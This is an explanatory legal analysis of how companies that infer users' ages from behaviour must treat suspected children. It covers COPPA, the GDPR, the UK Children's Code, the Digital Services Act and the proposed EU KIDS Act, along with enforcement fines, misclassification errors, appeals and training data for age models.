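An online game can't easily stop collecting data from a child, because it receives an IP address and touch data whenever someone plays. The company can suspend the child's account while it tries to reach a parent, or move the child to a version that collects only what the exceptions to parental consent allow. A general-audience game may also close the account. A mixed-audience game, which is made partly for children, can give them different activities, but FTC staff say it can't shut them out altogether, so a nine-year-old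 is more likely to be allowed to stay in one.

The company must contact a parent to seek consent. It may ask the player for a parent's contact details, but must delete them if it does not obtain consent within a reasonable time. The email address already on the account may not reach a parent, since a child who gave a false birth date may have signed up with her own address. The notice to the parent must state what information the company intends to collect, how it will use it and with whom it will share it.

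How a company must get a parent's consent depends on whether it discloses the child's personal information. If it uses the information only internally, a parent's reply to an email can be enough, provided the company takes a further step to confirm the consent. If it discloses the information, it needs a stronger method, such as a card payment or a check of the parent's identity document. Letting a child make personal information public in a chat room counts as disclosure, so many games would need the stronger method.

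The company also has to deal with the two weeks of touches, messages and session times it already holds. If the new consent mentions only future play, it will be unclear whether it covers those records. The cautious course is to isolate them as soon as the company knows she is a child, deny the recommendation system and the advertising team access to them, describe them in the notice, and delete them if the parent refuses or never replies. If the company has been sharing her data with advertisers, it should stop and tell them why. Under the FTC's reasoning about flags, the advertisers then have actual knowledge too.

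Many companies will prefer to delete everything, because it is quicker and doesn't require finding a parent. But this also deletes the history the model used to estimate the player's age. She can open a new account the same afternoon and register as 18 again, and the company will have no actual knowledge of her age until the model has analysed another two weeks of her play.

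## What an inferred age changes under the GDPR

If the player who registered as 18 lives in Dublin or Leeds, the game company has owed her duties since her first session. The GDPR has no counterpart to COPPA's actual-knowledge test. Its rules on fairness, security and default settings protect every user, and a company must fit its safeguards to the risks its processing creates. One of the recitals lists processing children's data among those risks. If a third of the players are children, the company has to design for children even if it can't identify any of them, and it can't avoid this duty by choosing not to build an age model.

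A company's knowledge still affects the penalty. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a regulator may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A company can be fined even if it didn't realise it was breaking the law, as long as it should have. If it had stored an estimate that a user was nine and nobody had acted on it, negligence would be easy to prove.

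The estimate also changes what the company must do for this particular player.

### Consent and the balance of interests

Suppose the company relies on consent to personalise its recommendations, and the player tapped "agree" on her first day. If she is below the national age of digital consent, Article 8 makes her consent invalid unless a parent gave or authorised it. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent describe processing based on such invalid consent as unlawful. A nine-year-old's consent was therefore invalid from the start, and the estimate removes the company's excuse for relying on it. The company has to get a parent to give or authorise consent, or stop whatever depended on it.

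The company may be able to continue processing that doesn't rely on consent because Article 8, unlike COPPA, applies only where a company relies on consent. If it stores the player's progress on the basis of legitimate interests, it may never have to contact her parents, because the GDPR has no general duty to tell parents that their child uses a service. This seems to leave a nine-year-old less protected, but it can protect a 15-year-old in Germany who asks a counselling service about an eating disorder. Recital 38 says that such services shouldn't need parental consent.

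The estimate also has to show whether the child is below the national age limit for consent under Article 8. If the estimate is "between 13 and 15", the child doesn't need a parent's authorisation in Sweden, where the limit is 13, but does in Germany, where it is 16. In France, where the limit is 15, the estimate is too broad to determine this, because 13- and 14-year-olds need authorisation and 15-year-olds don't.

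If the company relies on legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f) requires it to weigh them against the user's interests, "in particular where the data subject is a child". Companies tend to do this once for all their users. Once the company estimates that a user is nine, it has to consider whether the result still holds for that user. Logging IP addresses to stop attacks almost certainly passes, but suggesting strangers as friends because they play at the same hours probably doesn't. In a 2023 judgment, the Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could justify Meta's extensive tracking, particularly of a child.

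### Explanations, settings and advertising

Article 12 requires clear and plain language, especially in information meant for a child. Since the estimate is personal data, the company also has to explain that it estimates ages and what follows from the result. A nine-year-old is unlikely to read a privacy policy, but she could understand a message saying that the game has estimated that she may be under 13, that it has turned off chat with strangers, and that a grown-up can correct a mistake.

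Article 25 requires protective defaults for everyone. A company may process only the data it needs for each purpose, and may not make personal data available to an unlimited audience unless the user chooses to. The age estimate affects what the company can justify beyond that minimum. An adult may reasonably expect a game to offer public tournaments and location-based matches, but the company should have both switched off at the start for a nine-year-old. If the child's profile has been public for two weeks, the company should also hide the information already on it.

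The GDPR doesn't ban personalised advertising to children, but Recital 38's warning about marketing and user profiles counts heavily against it in the balance of interests. Anyone can object to direct marketing under Article 21, and the company must then stop. However, the fact that a young child hasn't objected would be a poor defence for the company.

The GDPR doesn't specify what score should trigger any of these changes, and a company doesn't have to use the same threshold for all of them. Turning off personalised advertising at a 40% chance that a player is a child does little harm to a misclassified adult, but asking that adult for a parent's email address at the same score would be unreasonable.

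### Data from before the estimate

The company still holds two weeks of touches, messages and session times. If it relied on the child's own consent to collect them, it had no valid legal basis, and Article 17 requires it to erase unlawfully processed data without undue delay. It can't keep the data by switching to legitimate interests, because the Board's consent guidelines don't allow a company to change the basis once consent turns out to be invalid.

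If the company relied on legitimate interests all along, what it must delete depends on how it uses the data. It can probably keep saved game levels but probably has to delete an advertising profile. If its terms exclude under-13s, the UK regulators' position is that it generally had no lawful basis for processing their data, which suggests it should delete nearly everything. It might keep a minimal record to stop the child from registering again, but it would struggle to justify keeping a full keystroke log for that purpose.

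Article 19 requires a company that erases data to tell the recipients it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The right to erasure in Article 17 covers data that an online service collected from someone as a child, and a recital explains that the person can still use this right as an adult. A woman of 25 could therefore ask a chatbot company to erase data she agreed to share at 12, even if no model ever identified her as a child.

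### The choice in the UK Children's Code

The UK's Children's Code turns these general duties into 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. Slaughter and May explain that courts must take the code into account, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance. They add that the underlying privacy duties may also require online retailers, ticket sellers and sports clubs to consider age assurance, including many that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover.

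Standard 3 contains the choice between establishing users' ages with suitable certainty and applying the code's standards to everyone.

How much certainty the first option requires depends on the service. A typed birth date may be enough for a colouring app that keeps drawings on the tablet, but not for a game that tracks location and lets strangers send messages. The code doesn't prescribe a method. The ICO considers which age-check products are available when it assesses compliance, so a check that was acceptable in 2021 may no longer be.

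Behavioural inference doesn't fit this option well, because the model can't yet estimate a new player's age. Until it can, the company has no more certainty about her age than her own declaration provides, so it should give her the child settings unless the risks are low. Most of the services in the ICO's review instead use the declared age in the meantime, which seems hard to reconcile with Standard 3 when the service is risky.

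The code describes children's needs in five age ranges: 0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17. An under-18 flag is enough to apply the standards, but the company needs a narrower age range to decide whether to explain its privacy settings with a cartoon or a page of text.

Under the second option, the company needs no age model. Every player starts with high privacy settings and with location and profiling switched off, unless the company has a compelling reason to do otherwise. Adults and children can both change these settings in a minute, so the code also expects the company to show children an explanation suited to them when they try.

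The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote part of this approach into the UK GDPR. Since February 2026, providers of services that children are likely to access must consider how best to protect and support children when designing their data processing. They must also take into account that children merit specific protection and have different needs at different ages. The ICO says that organisations already complying with the code will satisfy this duty, so Slaughter and May think it strengthens the code more than it changes anything. Like the code, the duty applies if children are likely to access the service, even if the company has not identified a particular child.

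### "Reasonable certainty" under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to COPPA, because one of its rules depends on what a company believes about an individual. Article 28(2) prohibits online platforms from showing a user advertisements based on profiling when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Under Article 28(3), platforms do not have to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor.

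An online platform stores what its users provide and makes it available to the public. A game with player-made worlds could qualify, but a single-player learning app or a private conversation with a chatbot normally would not. Micro and small enterprises are exempt, as Galissaire notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026).

Reasonable certainty must mean more than suspicion and less than proof, but the Act doesn't define it as a probability. In the earlier example, 18% of a service's users are minors, and the model flags 88% of the minors and 5% of the adults. About 79% of the flagged users are therefore minors. That is good evidence, but about one flagged user in five is an adult, so the flag alone may fall short of reasonable certainty.

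A model may give a 60% probability that a player is under 13 and a 97% probability that she is under 18, because most of the remaining probability falls on ages 13 to 17. The same output can therefore be too weak to establish actual knowledge under COPPA but strong enough to meet the "reasonable certainty" standard in Article 28(2) of the Digital Services Act. This holds only if the company has checked that the model's probabilities match how often players are really under those ages.

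As under COPPA, the company's own use of a flag also matters. If a company relies on a flag to move someone to a teenage version of a product, it can hardly argue that the flag is too uncertain to stop personalised advertising. The company may also stop the advertising at a lower score than the law requires.

Under Article 28(3), the advertising ban clearly doesn't require a platform that has never estimated ages to start. A platform that has already stored a confident estimate can't rely on this provision, because acting on the estimate requires no additional data. The case is harder when a platform holds years of viewing history but has never run an age model on it. The better reading is that Article 28 doesn't require the platform to build one. Although the history itself is arguably not "additional" data, running the model would create new personal data about every user, and a recital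 says that the ban shouldn't encourage platforms to collect ages before people use a service.

The broader duty to protect minors in Article 28(1), however, pushes platforms towards checking age. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification*, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on that duty focus on declaration, estimation and verification. SCL's *European Commission sets out approach for age verification* reports that the guidelines recommend verification for pornography and gambling. A 2026 Commission recommendation promotes verification in particular because it is more accurate. None of these documents sets a score that counts as reasonable certainty, and a Commission text on EUR-Lex notes that no voluntary technical standards for age assurance exist yet under the Act.

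Despite Article 28(3) of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission has criticised how platforms keep children out. In April 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed and reduced the risk of under-13s using Instagram and Facebook, a finding Meta can still contest. The largest platforms have separate duties to deal with such risks.

### Cases about how companies established age

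Data protection authorities in the UK, Ireland and Italy have penalised five companies, one of them twice, in cases involving how they handled users' ages. The Irish and Italian fines also cover other failings.

| Service | Regulator and year | Failing related to age | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | ICO, UK, 2023 | Let under-13s use the service without parental consent | £12.7 million |
| TikTok | Data Protection Commission, Ireland, 2023 | Did not properly consider the risks to under-13s who got in | €345 million |
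| ChatGPT | Garante, Italy, 2024 | Had no age check | €15 million |
| Replika | Garante, Italy, 2025 | Had no age check, despite excluding minors | €5 million |
| Imgur | ICO, UK, 2026 | Had no effective age check | £247,590 |
| Reddit | ICO, UK, 2026 | Barred under-13s in its terms but did not enforce this | £14.47 million |

In the UK case against TikTok, the ICO estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 used the app in 2020, although its terms barred them. It also found that some senior employees had heard internal concerns about these children and that TikTok hadn't responded adequately. This knowledge made the company's position worse, though the breach didn't depend on it. TikTok appealed, and in July 2025 a tribunal rejected its preliminary argument that the ICO had no power to issue the fine.

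The Irish case was mainly about settings, such as accounts that were public by default. The Italian regulator wanted the decision to find against TikTok's age check too. The European Data Protection Board had serious doubts about the check, but said it had too little information about the state of the art in 2020 to reach a conclusion. TikTok challenged the decision in court. Regulators now have far more evidence about the alternatives, so a company would be unwise to count on the same uncertainty.

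Reddit and Imgur both relied on their terms and conditions to exclude children, which the ICO considered insufficient without a measure that actually kept them out. Reddit said it would appeal and objected that the regulator wanted it to collect more private information about every UK user. That is a fair privacy concern about age checks, but it doesn't explain how Reddit could lawfully process the data of children whom its own terms exclude. The ICO has asked the government to streamline data protection appeals, according to Slaughter and May.

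The Italian cases concern chatbots. In February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, the developer of the AI companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had no age check and didn't block users even when they said they were minors. When the Garante fined Luka two years later, it still found faults in the age check the company had since added.

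OpenAI's fine also covered the legal basis for training ChatGPT and a data breach the company hadn't reported to the regulator. OpenAI called the amount disproportionate and challenged the fine, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026. The Italian proceedings still changed ChatGPT, because OpenAI had added an age question in 2023 to get a temporary ban lifted.

None of these decisions was based on a company ignoring a behavioural estimate of age, so they don't show how much confidence an estimate needs before a European regulator treats it as decisive. Regulators mostly penalised companies for not investigating their users' ages. A general-audience company that never does so is fairly safe under COPPA but in danger in Europe.

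### The EU KIDS Act proposal

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, a regulation that would directly require many services to carry out age assurance. It is unrelated to the US bill of the same name. *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents the regulation as a way to protect minors from risky services and replace differing national age limits with one. Because it is still a proposal, every rule below could change.

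Article 6 of the planned EU KIDS Act, its best-known provision, would set a minimum age of 15 for holding one's own account on social networks and video-sharing platforms with certain risky features, such as contact with strangers or recommendations based on profiling. Dreyer observes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that every large platform today has at least one of these features. Parents could set up restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, limited to one hour of use a day. Younger children could use only specially designed video services, through a parent's account.

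Platforms would have six months to find out whether existing account holders are under 15. They would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they couldn't determine. They could skip the check for anyone they can assume with "high certainty" to be old enough. The Commission's examples of grounds for that assumption are the date the account was opened and stored credit card details.

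Both examples are simple forms of age inference. An account from 2010 almost certainly belongs to someone over 15, unless a parent has passed it on to a child, and a stored card may belong to a parent. If these clues are good enough, a platform could argue that a well-tested behavioural model is too. The argument is plausible for confirming that a 40-year-old is old enough, but weak for a 15-year-old, who behaves much like a 14-year-old.

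The proposal's design duties would cover more services than its age limit would, including online games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots. Galissaire explains that a provider could lift these duties only for users whom age assurance had shown to be adults. In the game example, the player would keep the protections meant for minors whatever birth date she typed. The estimate that she is probably nine would hardly matter for these duties, because the company would need evidence of her age only to remove protections.

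This changes which of a model's errors matter most. On the service with a million users, 180,000 of them minors, a model that classifies 12% of minors as adults would remove protection from 21,600 of them. The 41,000 adults it wrongly flags would keep the minors' settings until they proved their age. A company would therefore have to measure what share of the people it labels as adults really are adults, instead of what share of those it labels as children are children.

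Chapter V of the proposal specifies when providers must use verification and when they may use other methods, such as estimation, so it determines whether a company could use a behavioural model for this purpose. The regulation would not change Article 8 of the GDPR. A 15-year-old in Germany could open her own account, but her parents would still have to authorise any processing based on consent.

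Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defends the proposed EU KIDS Act as "reversing the burden of proof", so that platforms must show they are safe by design. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that fines could reach 6% of global annual revenue. He also reports that platforms could meet the age-assurance requirement by integrating the Commission's open-source age verification tool, which the Commission expected to release by the end of 2026.

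Civil-liberties groups and the technology industry, which often disagree, raise similar objections to the EU Kids Act. *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* (Schmon, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the law would put services behind age gates and undermine all users' privacy. *EU Online Age Checks Make Privacy Trade-Offs Unavoidable, CCIA Europe Warns* (Peters, 2026), from a technology trade association, objects that adults would have to prove their age too, that the four age brackets (under 3, 3 to 13, 13 to 15, and 15 to 18) would strain data minimisation, and that services would have to verify who is whose parent. The director of the European Consumer Organisation agrees that children need better protection, but told The New York Times that age verification is "not a silver bullet". In the Euronews opinion piece *The EU KIDS Act* (2026),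 the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that companies whose services aren't aimed at children could also face new obligations.

The Commission has a reasonable answer to the objection about adults, who could use anonymous cryptographic proofs of age. The objection about families is harder to answer, since proving that a woman is over 18 doesn't prove that she is a particular child's mother. Behavioural inference could become less common or more common. A cheap, anonymous proof of age would make much profiling unnecessary, but a company that fears losing adults at an age gate would have a new reason to infer their ages from data it already holds.

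The public feedback period closed on 26 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). The proposal needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The age limit may change. In a non-binding report, members of the European Parliament voted by 483 to 92 for a minimum age of 16, with access from 13 if a parent consents (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). A company that now builds its model around 15 may have to rebuild it for 16.

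## Wrong, uncertain and changing inferences

A player whom the model classifies as nine years old may be a 31-year-old who likes simple games, or a teenager whose little brother borrows her phone. The GDPR gives rights to whoever the data describe, so all of these people can use them, whereas COPPA gives rights to the parents of children under 13.

| What happens | Who bears the error | Remedy under the GDPR | Remedy under COPPA |
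|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes a child for an adult | The child | Correction, if someone notices | Her parent can review and delete her data |
| The model flags an adult | The adult | Correction, objection, sometimes human review | None |
| The score is close to the threshold | People just above or below the age limit | The same rights, but better evidence of age is hard to find | Only for parents of under-13s |
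| The estimate keeps changing, or mixes several people | Everyone who uses the account | Correction, which may be wrong for the next user | A parent can act on her own child's data |

A child whom the model mistakes for an adult is the least likely to complain. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, someone whose teenage protections would end too soon can keep them by verifying her age. A careful 17-year-old might do that, but a child who lied to get the adult version won't.

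Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* puts the number of teenagers using ChatGPT at around 100 million a week. At the 12% error rate that the Wall Street Journal reported, the model would classify 12 million of them as adults. The number of errors should be lower, because OpenAI also protects teenagers who give their true age. OpenAI told the Journal that its model performs to industry standards and that no such system will be completely foolproof.

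Adults notice when age-prediction models mistake them for minors, but nobody seems to publish a count of these errors. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) describes "countless" adult accounts that YouTube's model wrongly flagged, but gives no rate.

### Who gets misclassified

The large platforms do not appear to publish separate error rates for disabled people or second-language speakers. The best available evidence is from interviews. For *Making age assurance work for everyone*, Hilton and King spoke to British children in care, children with special educational needs or disabilities, and children outside mainstream school, as well as to parents, carers and companies. The interviews show which errors people expect, but not how often those errors happen.

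A ten-year-old boy said that he types more slowly than his friends and spells badly, so a model would probably estimate his age as five or six. A 16-year-old worried that a site might remove someone with Down's syndrome who was old enough to use it. The mother of a boy with Down's syndrome said he has the interests of a younger child, and feared that a wrong estimate would carry over to other platforms. Company staff were concerned about models that estimate age from the quality of a person's English, which also depends on first language, education and any speech impediment. Shaffique and van der Hof add that what counts as typical behaviour for an age differs between cultures.

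Most of these errors make someone look younger than she is, and a low overall error rate can hide them. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 2% of 970,000 people aged 13 or over. Suppose 3% of those people have a condition that affects how they touch or type, and the model flags 30% of that group. The group would account for 8,730 of the 19,400 false flags, or 45%, and the overall rate would still be 2%.

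However, many of the people Hilton and King interviewed liked behavioural methods, and often thought them more inclusive than identity checks. Children in care often have no passport, so a model that gets some of their ages wrong may still exclude fewer of them than a document check would.

### Near the threshold

Suppose a model's age estimates have errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. With a threshold of 18, it would classify about 31% of people who have just turned 17 as adults and about 31% of those who have just turned 19 as minors.

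A service can protect children by adding a margin, as British shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification before selling alcohol. The margin moves almost all the inconvenience to young adults. A service that accepts only people whose estimated age is 21 or more lets through about 2% of 17-year-olds but stops 84% of 19-year-olds.

### Estimates that change

Repeating the estimate also increases an adult's chance of being wrongly flagged as a child. If she has a 1% chance of being flagged each week, and each week's error is independent, her chance of being flagged at least once in a year is $1 - 0.99^{52}$, or about 41%. Real errors tend to fall on the same people repeatedly, so fewer adults would be affected. But wrong flags still accumulate if each one stays until the adult proves her age.

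A company can make a player's settings change less often by averaging her score over several weeks and using two thresholds. For example, it could add protections when the average rises above 0.8 and remove them only when it falls below 0.4. A player whose average moves between 0.75 and 0.85 would keep the same settings instead of losing and regaining chat every few days, though those settings may still be wrong for her age.

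Users also get older. A company that stores "under 13" without a date or an estimated age cannot tell when the label should expire.

On a shared device, an accurate estimate of the current user's age can be wrong for the account's owner. One 12-year-old girl told Hilton and King that her younger brother watches *Peppa Pig* on her phone and that her mother borrows it too. Correcting the account's age to 12 would still leave it wrong whenever either of them used the phone. Some people in the industry see an advantage here, because a model that tracks behaviour closely might detect when a different member of the household picks up the controller.

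### Access, correction and objection under the GDPR

Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, given what the company uses them for. The game company could argue that an 80% score is accurate even for a 31-year-old, because four in five people with that score are children. That is true of the group, but once the company stores "under 13" on her account and turns off her chat, it has a false record of her age. It could probably keep a log of the model's original output if it marked the result as wrong and stopped acting on it.

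Users can't ask for a wrong age estimate to be corrected if they don't know about the profiling, as Shaffique and van der Hof point out. The European Data Protection Board expects companies to explain how users can challenge a wrong decision before processing any data for age assurance. ChatGPT's settings show whether OpenAI treats an account as under 18 or as 18 and over, but not the score or signals behind that decision. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, users can ask for a copy of their personal data, which should include any age estimate the company has stored.

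Article 16 of the GDPR gives a user the right to have an inaccurate age estimate corrected, and the company normally has a month to respond. Article 18 lets the user require the company to stop using the disputed data, with some exceptions, while it checks their accuracy. A nine-year-old could use the same right to suspend use of the estimate that protects her, so the company needs a safe default that doesn't depend on the estimate.

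The right to object in Article 21 applies to the profiling itself, even if the estimate is correct. If the company relies on legitimate interests, it must stop profiling a user when she objects, unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. Child safety could be such a ground while her age is uncertain, but it is a much weaker one once she has proved that she is 31. OpenAI's email address for objections matters because a system in which users could object only by showing a document would be hard to defend.

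### Is an age score itself a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on someone. Whether it covers an age score depends largely on *SCHUFA*, a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the agency explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

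The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without an explanation. The agency could have said that it owed her none because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

A vendor that sells age scores to game companies is in a similar position. If its customers lock almost every account it scores as under 13, the vendor is probably making the decision and has to comply with Article 22 itself. If a game company runs its own model and its software locks the account, *SCHUFA* is hardly needed, because the same company makes the estimate and acts on it.

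Human review makes the answer less certain. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the score. Someone challenging an age model would need similar evidence, such as how often moderators overrule it. Moderators who reject a third of its flags are probably making real decisions, but if they approve 99% after a few seconds each, the score may well be the decision. A low rejection rate could also mean the model is very accurate, so a court would have to look at what the moderators examine.

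The effect must also be significant. Closing an account will often qualify, since the user may lose her messages, contacts and everything she has made. The European Data Protection Board says that fully automated age assurance can have legal effects, for instance on freedom of expression, or at least similarly significant ones, depending on the content and service.

Feature restrictions are harder to classify under Article 22. Losing personalised advertising is hardly comparable to being refused a loan. Losing violent roleplay in a chatbot would be trivial for most adults, but perhaps not for a novelist who uses it for work. Losing a game's chat could be significant for a disabled teenager whose friends are mostly in the game. How long a restriction lasts and how easily the user can remove it probably matter too. Most settings for teenagers are likely to fall short of the Article 22 threshold,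 but a company shouldn't assume this for users who depend heavily on the features it removes.

If Article 22 applies, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, rests on explicit consent, or is authorised by EU or national law. Shaffique and van der Hof argue that the first two exceptions are circular, just like contract and consent as lawful bases. They know of no law that authorises behavioural profiling for age, and find it inconceivable that a legislature would pass one. The last claim seems too strong given how quickly governments are legislating on age checks, but none of the exceptions seems to fit clearly at present.

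Recital 71 adds that such decisions "should not concern a child". Read literally, this would prevent a model from protecting the children it identifies. The European Data Protection Board accepts limited exceptions, such as decisions necessary to protect a child's welfare. The Board's position helps a company explain why it is using one of the three exceptions in Article 22, but doesn't add a fourth. It is safer to let software apply mild, reversible protections and have a person decide whether to close an account.

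These rules now differ in the UK, which replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act generally allows companies to make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest a decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

### Why COPPA gives a flagged adult nothing

Section 312.6 of the COPPA Rule (eCFR, *Right of parent to review personal information provided by a child*) lets a parent review the information itself, stop its collection or use, and have it deleted. The operator must make sure that the person asking is the child's parent, without making the process unduly burdensome. If the parent refuses further collection or has the data deleted, the operator may generally end the service for that child.

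If a model fails to recognise that a user is a child, her mother can still use these rights when she finds the account, even if it lists a false age. A general-audience operator can also learn from the mother's request that the user is a child. If the child shares the account with her father, the rights cover only the data collected from her, which may be difficult to separate from his.

Section 312.6 of the COPPA Rule doesn't give parents a right to correct data. If a model estimates that an eight-year-old is 12 and gives her the wrong settings, her parent can have data deleted but can't use the section to make the operator record the right age.

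An adult wrongly flagged as a child has even less recourse. The section gives her no rights over her own data, because she isn't a child and the operator has collected nothing from a child of hers. COPPA limits what companies may do with children's information but doesn't guarantee adults access to a service, so an operator doesn't violate the rule by mistakenly closing a 31-year-old's account.

The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 enforcement statement includes a condition on accuracy, but it gives a user whose age was inferred wrongly no right to enforce that condition. The user has to rely on the company's own appeal process or on other laws. In California, for example, consumers have a right to ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information, which can include inferences.

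### Appeals that ask for a face or a document

An adult whom the model misclassifies as a child often has to provide the face scan or document that inference was meant to make unnecessary. In January, OpenAI promised a "fast, simple" correction by selfie, but according to its current help page, the verification service Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document in some countries, including Italy.

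Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age. A date of birth is more detail than it needs to confirm that someone is over 18, so an appeal can leave the company with more precise personal data than it had before the mistake. TechRadar reports that many adults mind the extra step less than having to give up more personal details because a chatbot misjudged their age.

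If a model wrongly flags 5% of adults as children, inference still spares the other 95% from having to prove their age. But the 5% aren't a random sample, and some of them will also struggle with the appeal. Hilton and King found that facial age estimation worked less well for people with darker skin or atypical facial features, though they note progress since, particularly for darker skin. An adult with Down's syndrome could therefore be mistaken for a child first because of how she types and then because of how she looks. The mother in their study thought her son would probably give up if a site demanded an ID. A 15-year-old in care whom a model mistakes for an 11-year-old may have no document to prove their age.

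The European Data Protection Board says that services should offer viable alternatives to people who can't or don't want to use a particular method. A company could accept a long account history or a payment card already on file, or let a parent or carer vouch for a teenager. This evidence is weaker than a passport, but often good enough to restore chat.

A selfie check may also fall short legally. If a company relies on contract or explicit consent under Article 22, users have a right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. An automatic face scan only replaces one automated estimate with another, so users should be able to contact a person when the scan fails.

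### What to do when the model is unsure

Every service needs a default for users whose age remains uncertain. Suppose a model can't classify 100,000 people. 70,000 are adults who gave their true age, and 30,000 are minors, 20,000 of whom registered as adults. The service asks the 90,000 registered adults for a face scan. Assume that 80% of the real adults complete it and pass, 5% of the minors asked also pass, and everyone else gets child settings.

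| Default | Minors with adult settings | Adults with child settings | People asked for a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the declared age | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Apply child settings to everyone | 0 | 70,000 | 0 |
| Ask again, with a face scan | 1,000 | 14,000 | 90,000 |

If a service believes the declared age, all the errors fall on children, who mostly won't notice. This is reasonable for a harmless feature such as the colour scheme, but a poor choice for messages from strangers. Defaulting to child settings puts the errors on adults, who can at least complain. OpenAI does this when it isn't confident about someone's age. The burden on adults depends on what they lose and how easily they can get it back, so in practice many of the 70,000 would take the scan anyway.

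Asking again produces few errors in this example, but only because the second question is harder to answer falsely. If the service only asked for another birth date, most of the 20,000 minors would presumably repeat the first one. The service also collects 90,000 faces to correct 19,000 false ages. Asking only when someone tries to open a risky feature would considerably reduce the number of faces collected.

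In the United States, a company that applies child settings to all 100,000 of its users should record each user as "age unknown, child settings on" rather than "under 13". Marking them all "under 13" creates evidence that the company knew they were children, even though some are adults. It also makes the company more likely to look for the parents of adult users.

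## Training and testing an age model on children's data

Training an age model and measuring its error rate both require data from people whose ages the company knows, including children. Users recorded as "age unknown" can't serve either purpose. A model trained only on adults could flag a nine-year-old's play as unusual, but it couldn't distinguish her from an adult who plays unusually.

### Where the age labels come from

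| Source of the age | Whom it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's declaration | Everyone who registers | Children who lied have an adult's label |
| A parent | Children whose parents set up the account | Misses children who signed up alone |
| A face scan | Users who wanted a feature that required one | The face model also makes errors |
| A document | Mostly adults and older teenagers | Few young children have one to show |
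| A research study | Volunteers | Small, and rarely uses the company's own product |
| A credit agency | Adults with a credit history | Someone without a record may be a child or an adult |

Face scans look like the best source of age labels for a large service, but a behavioural model trained on those labels will copy their errors. If the face model estimates that many 12-year-olds are 14, the behavioural model will learn to do the same. Testing against more face scans wouldn't reveal the problem.

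Researchers usually get children's ages from their parents. For the 2018 phone study, Nguyen and colleagues obtained the children's spoken assent and their parents' written permission. Most of the adults in the study were these parents, which made recruitment easier but gave the model a narrow sample of adults to learn from.

### What false birth dates do to a model

A service that turns away anyone who enters an age under 13 has almost no accounts labelled "under 13". Many children under 13 still use it, but their accounts are labelled with older ages. The service therefore can't train an under-13 model on declared ages.

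A model that separates minors from adults can at least start from declared ages. Suppose a share $c$ of minors register as adults, no adults register as minors, and lying has nothing to do with how a minor behaves. A well-calibrated model then learns

$$P(\text{registered as a minor} \mid \text{behaviour}) = (1-c)\,P(\text{minor} \mid \text{behaviour})$$

If the share of minors who lie about their age, $c$, is 22%, as in Ofcom's survey, a user who is certainly a minor scores only 0.78. If $c$ were 60%, the same user would score 0.40, and a threshold of 0.5 would identify no minors. A company that knew $c$ could correct this by dividing every score by $1-c$.

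In practice, children who lie about their age probably do behave differently from those who don't. A child who registers as 18 may want adult features and have older friends. The false labels are then concentrated among the children the model is supposed to find, and dividing the scores doesn't correct that.

False labels also distort tests. The earlier service has a million users, 180,000 of them minors, and a model that flags 88% of minors and 5% of adults. If 22% of the minors registered as adults and the model flags them as often as the others, a test against declared ages shows 75,848 adults wrongly flagged. But 34,848 of these are minors the model correctly flagged, so its precision appears to be 62% when it is 79%. An engineer who adjusted the model to remove these apparent errors would train it to miss minors who lie about their age.

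The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 enforcement statement encourages other ways of determining age, partly because of doubts about self-declaration. However, self-declared ages are also the cheapest labels for training an age model to replace self-declaration.

### Keeping and sharing training data under COPPA

The amended COPPA Rule requires an operator to have a written retention policy for children's personal information (eCFR, *Data retention and deletion requirements*). The policy must state why the operator collects the information, the business need for keeping it, and when the operator will delete it. The operator must include the policy in its online notice and may not keep the information indefinitely.

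An operator can list model training among its purposes for keeping children's data. The FTC had proposed to prohibit keeping data for any "secondary purpose", and an advertising trade group asked whether that would include improving a product. The FTC dropped the phrase and explained that an operator may collect information for several purposes, including improving its service, if its notice gives a business need and a deletion date for each. A learning app could therefore tell parents that it keeps touch records for a year to train and test an age model, though it would still need their consent.

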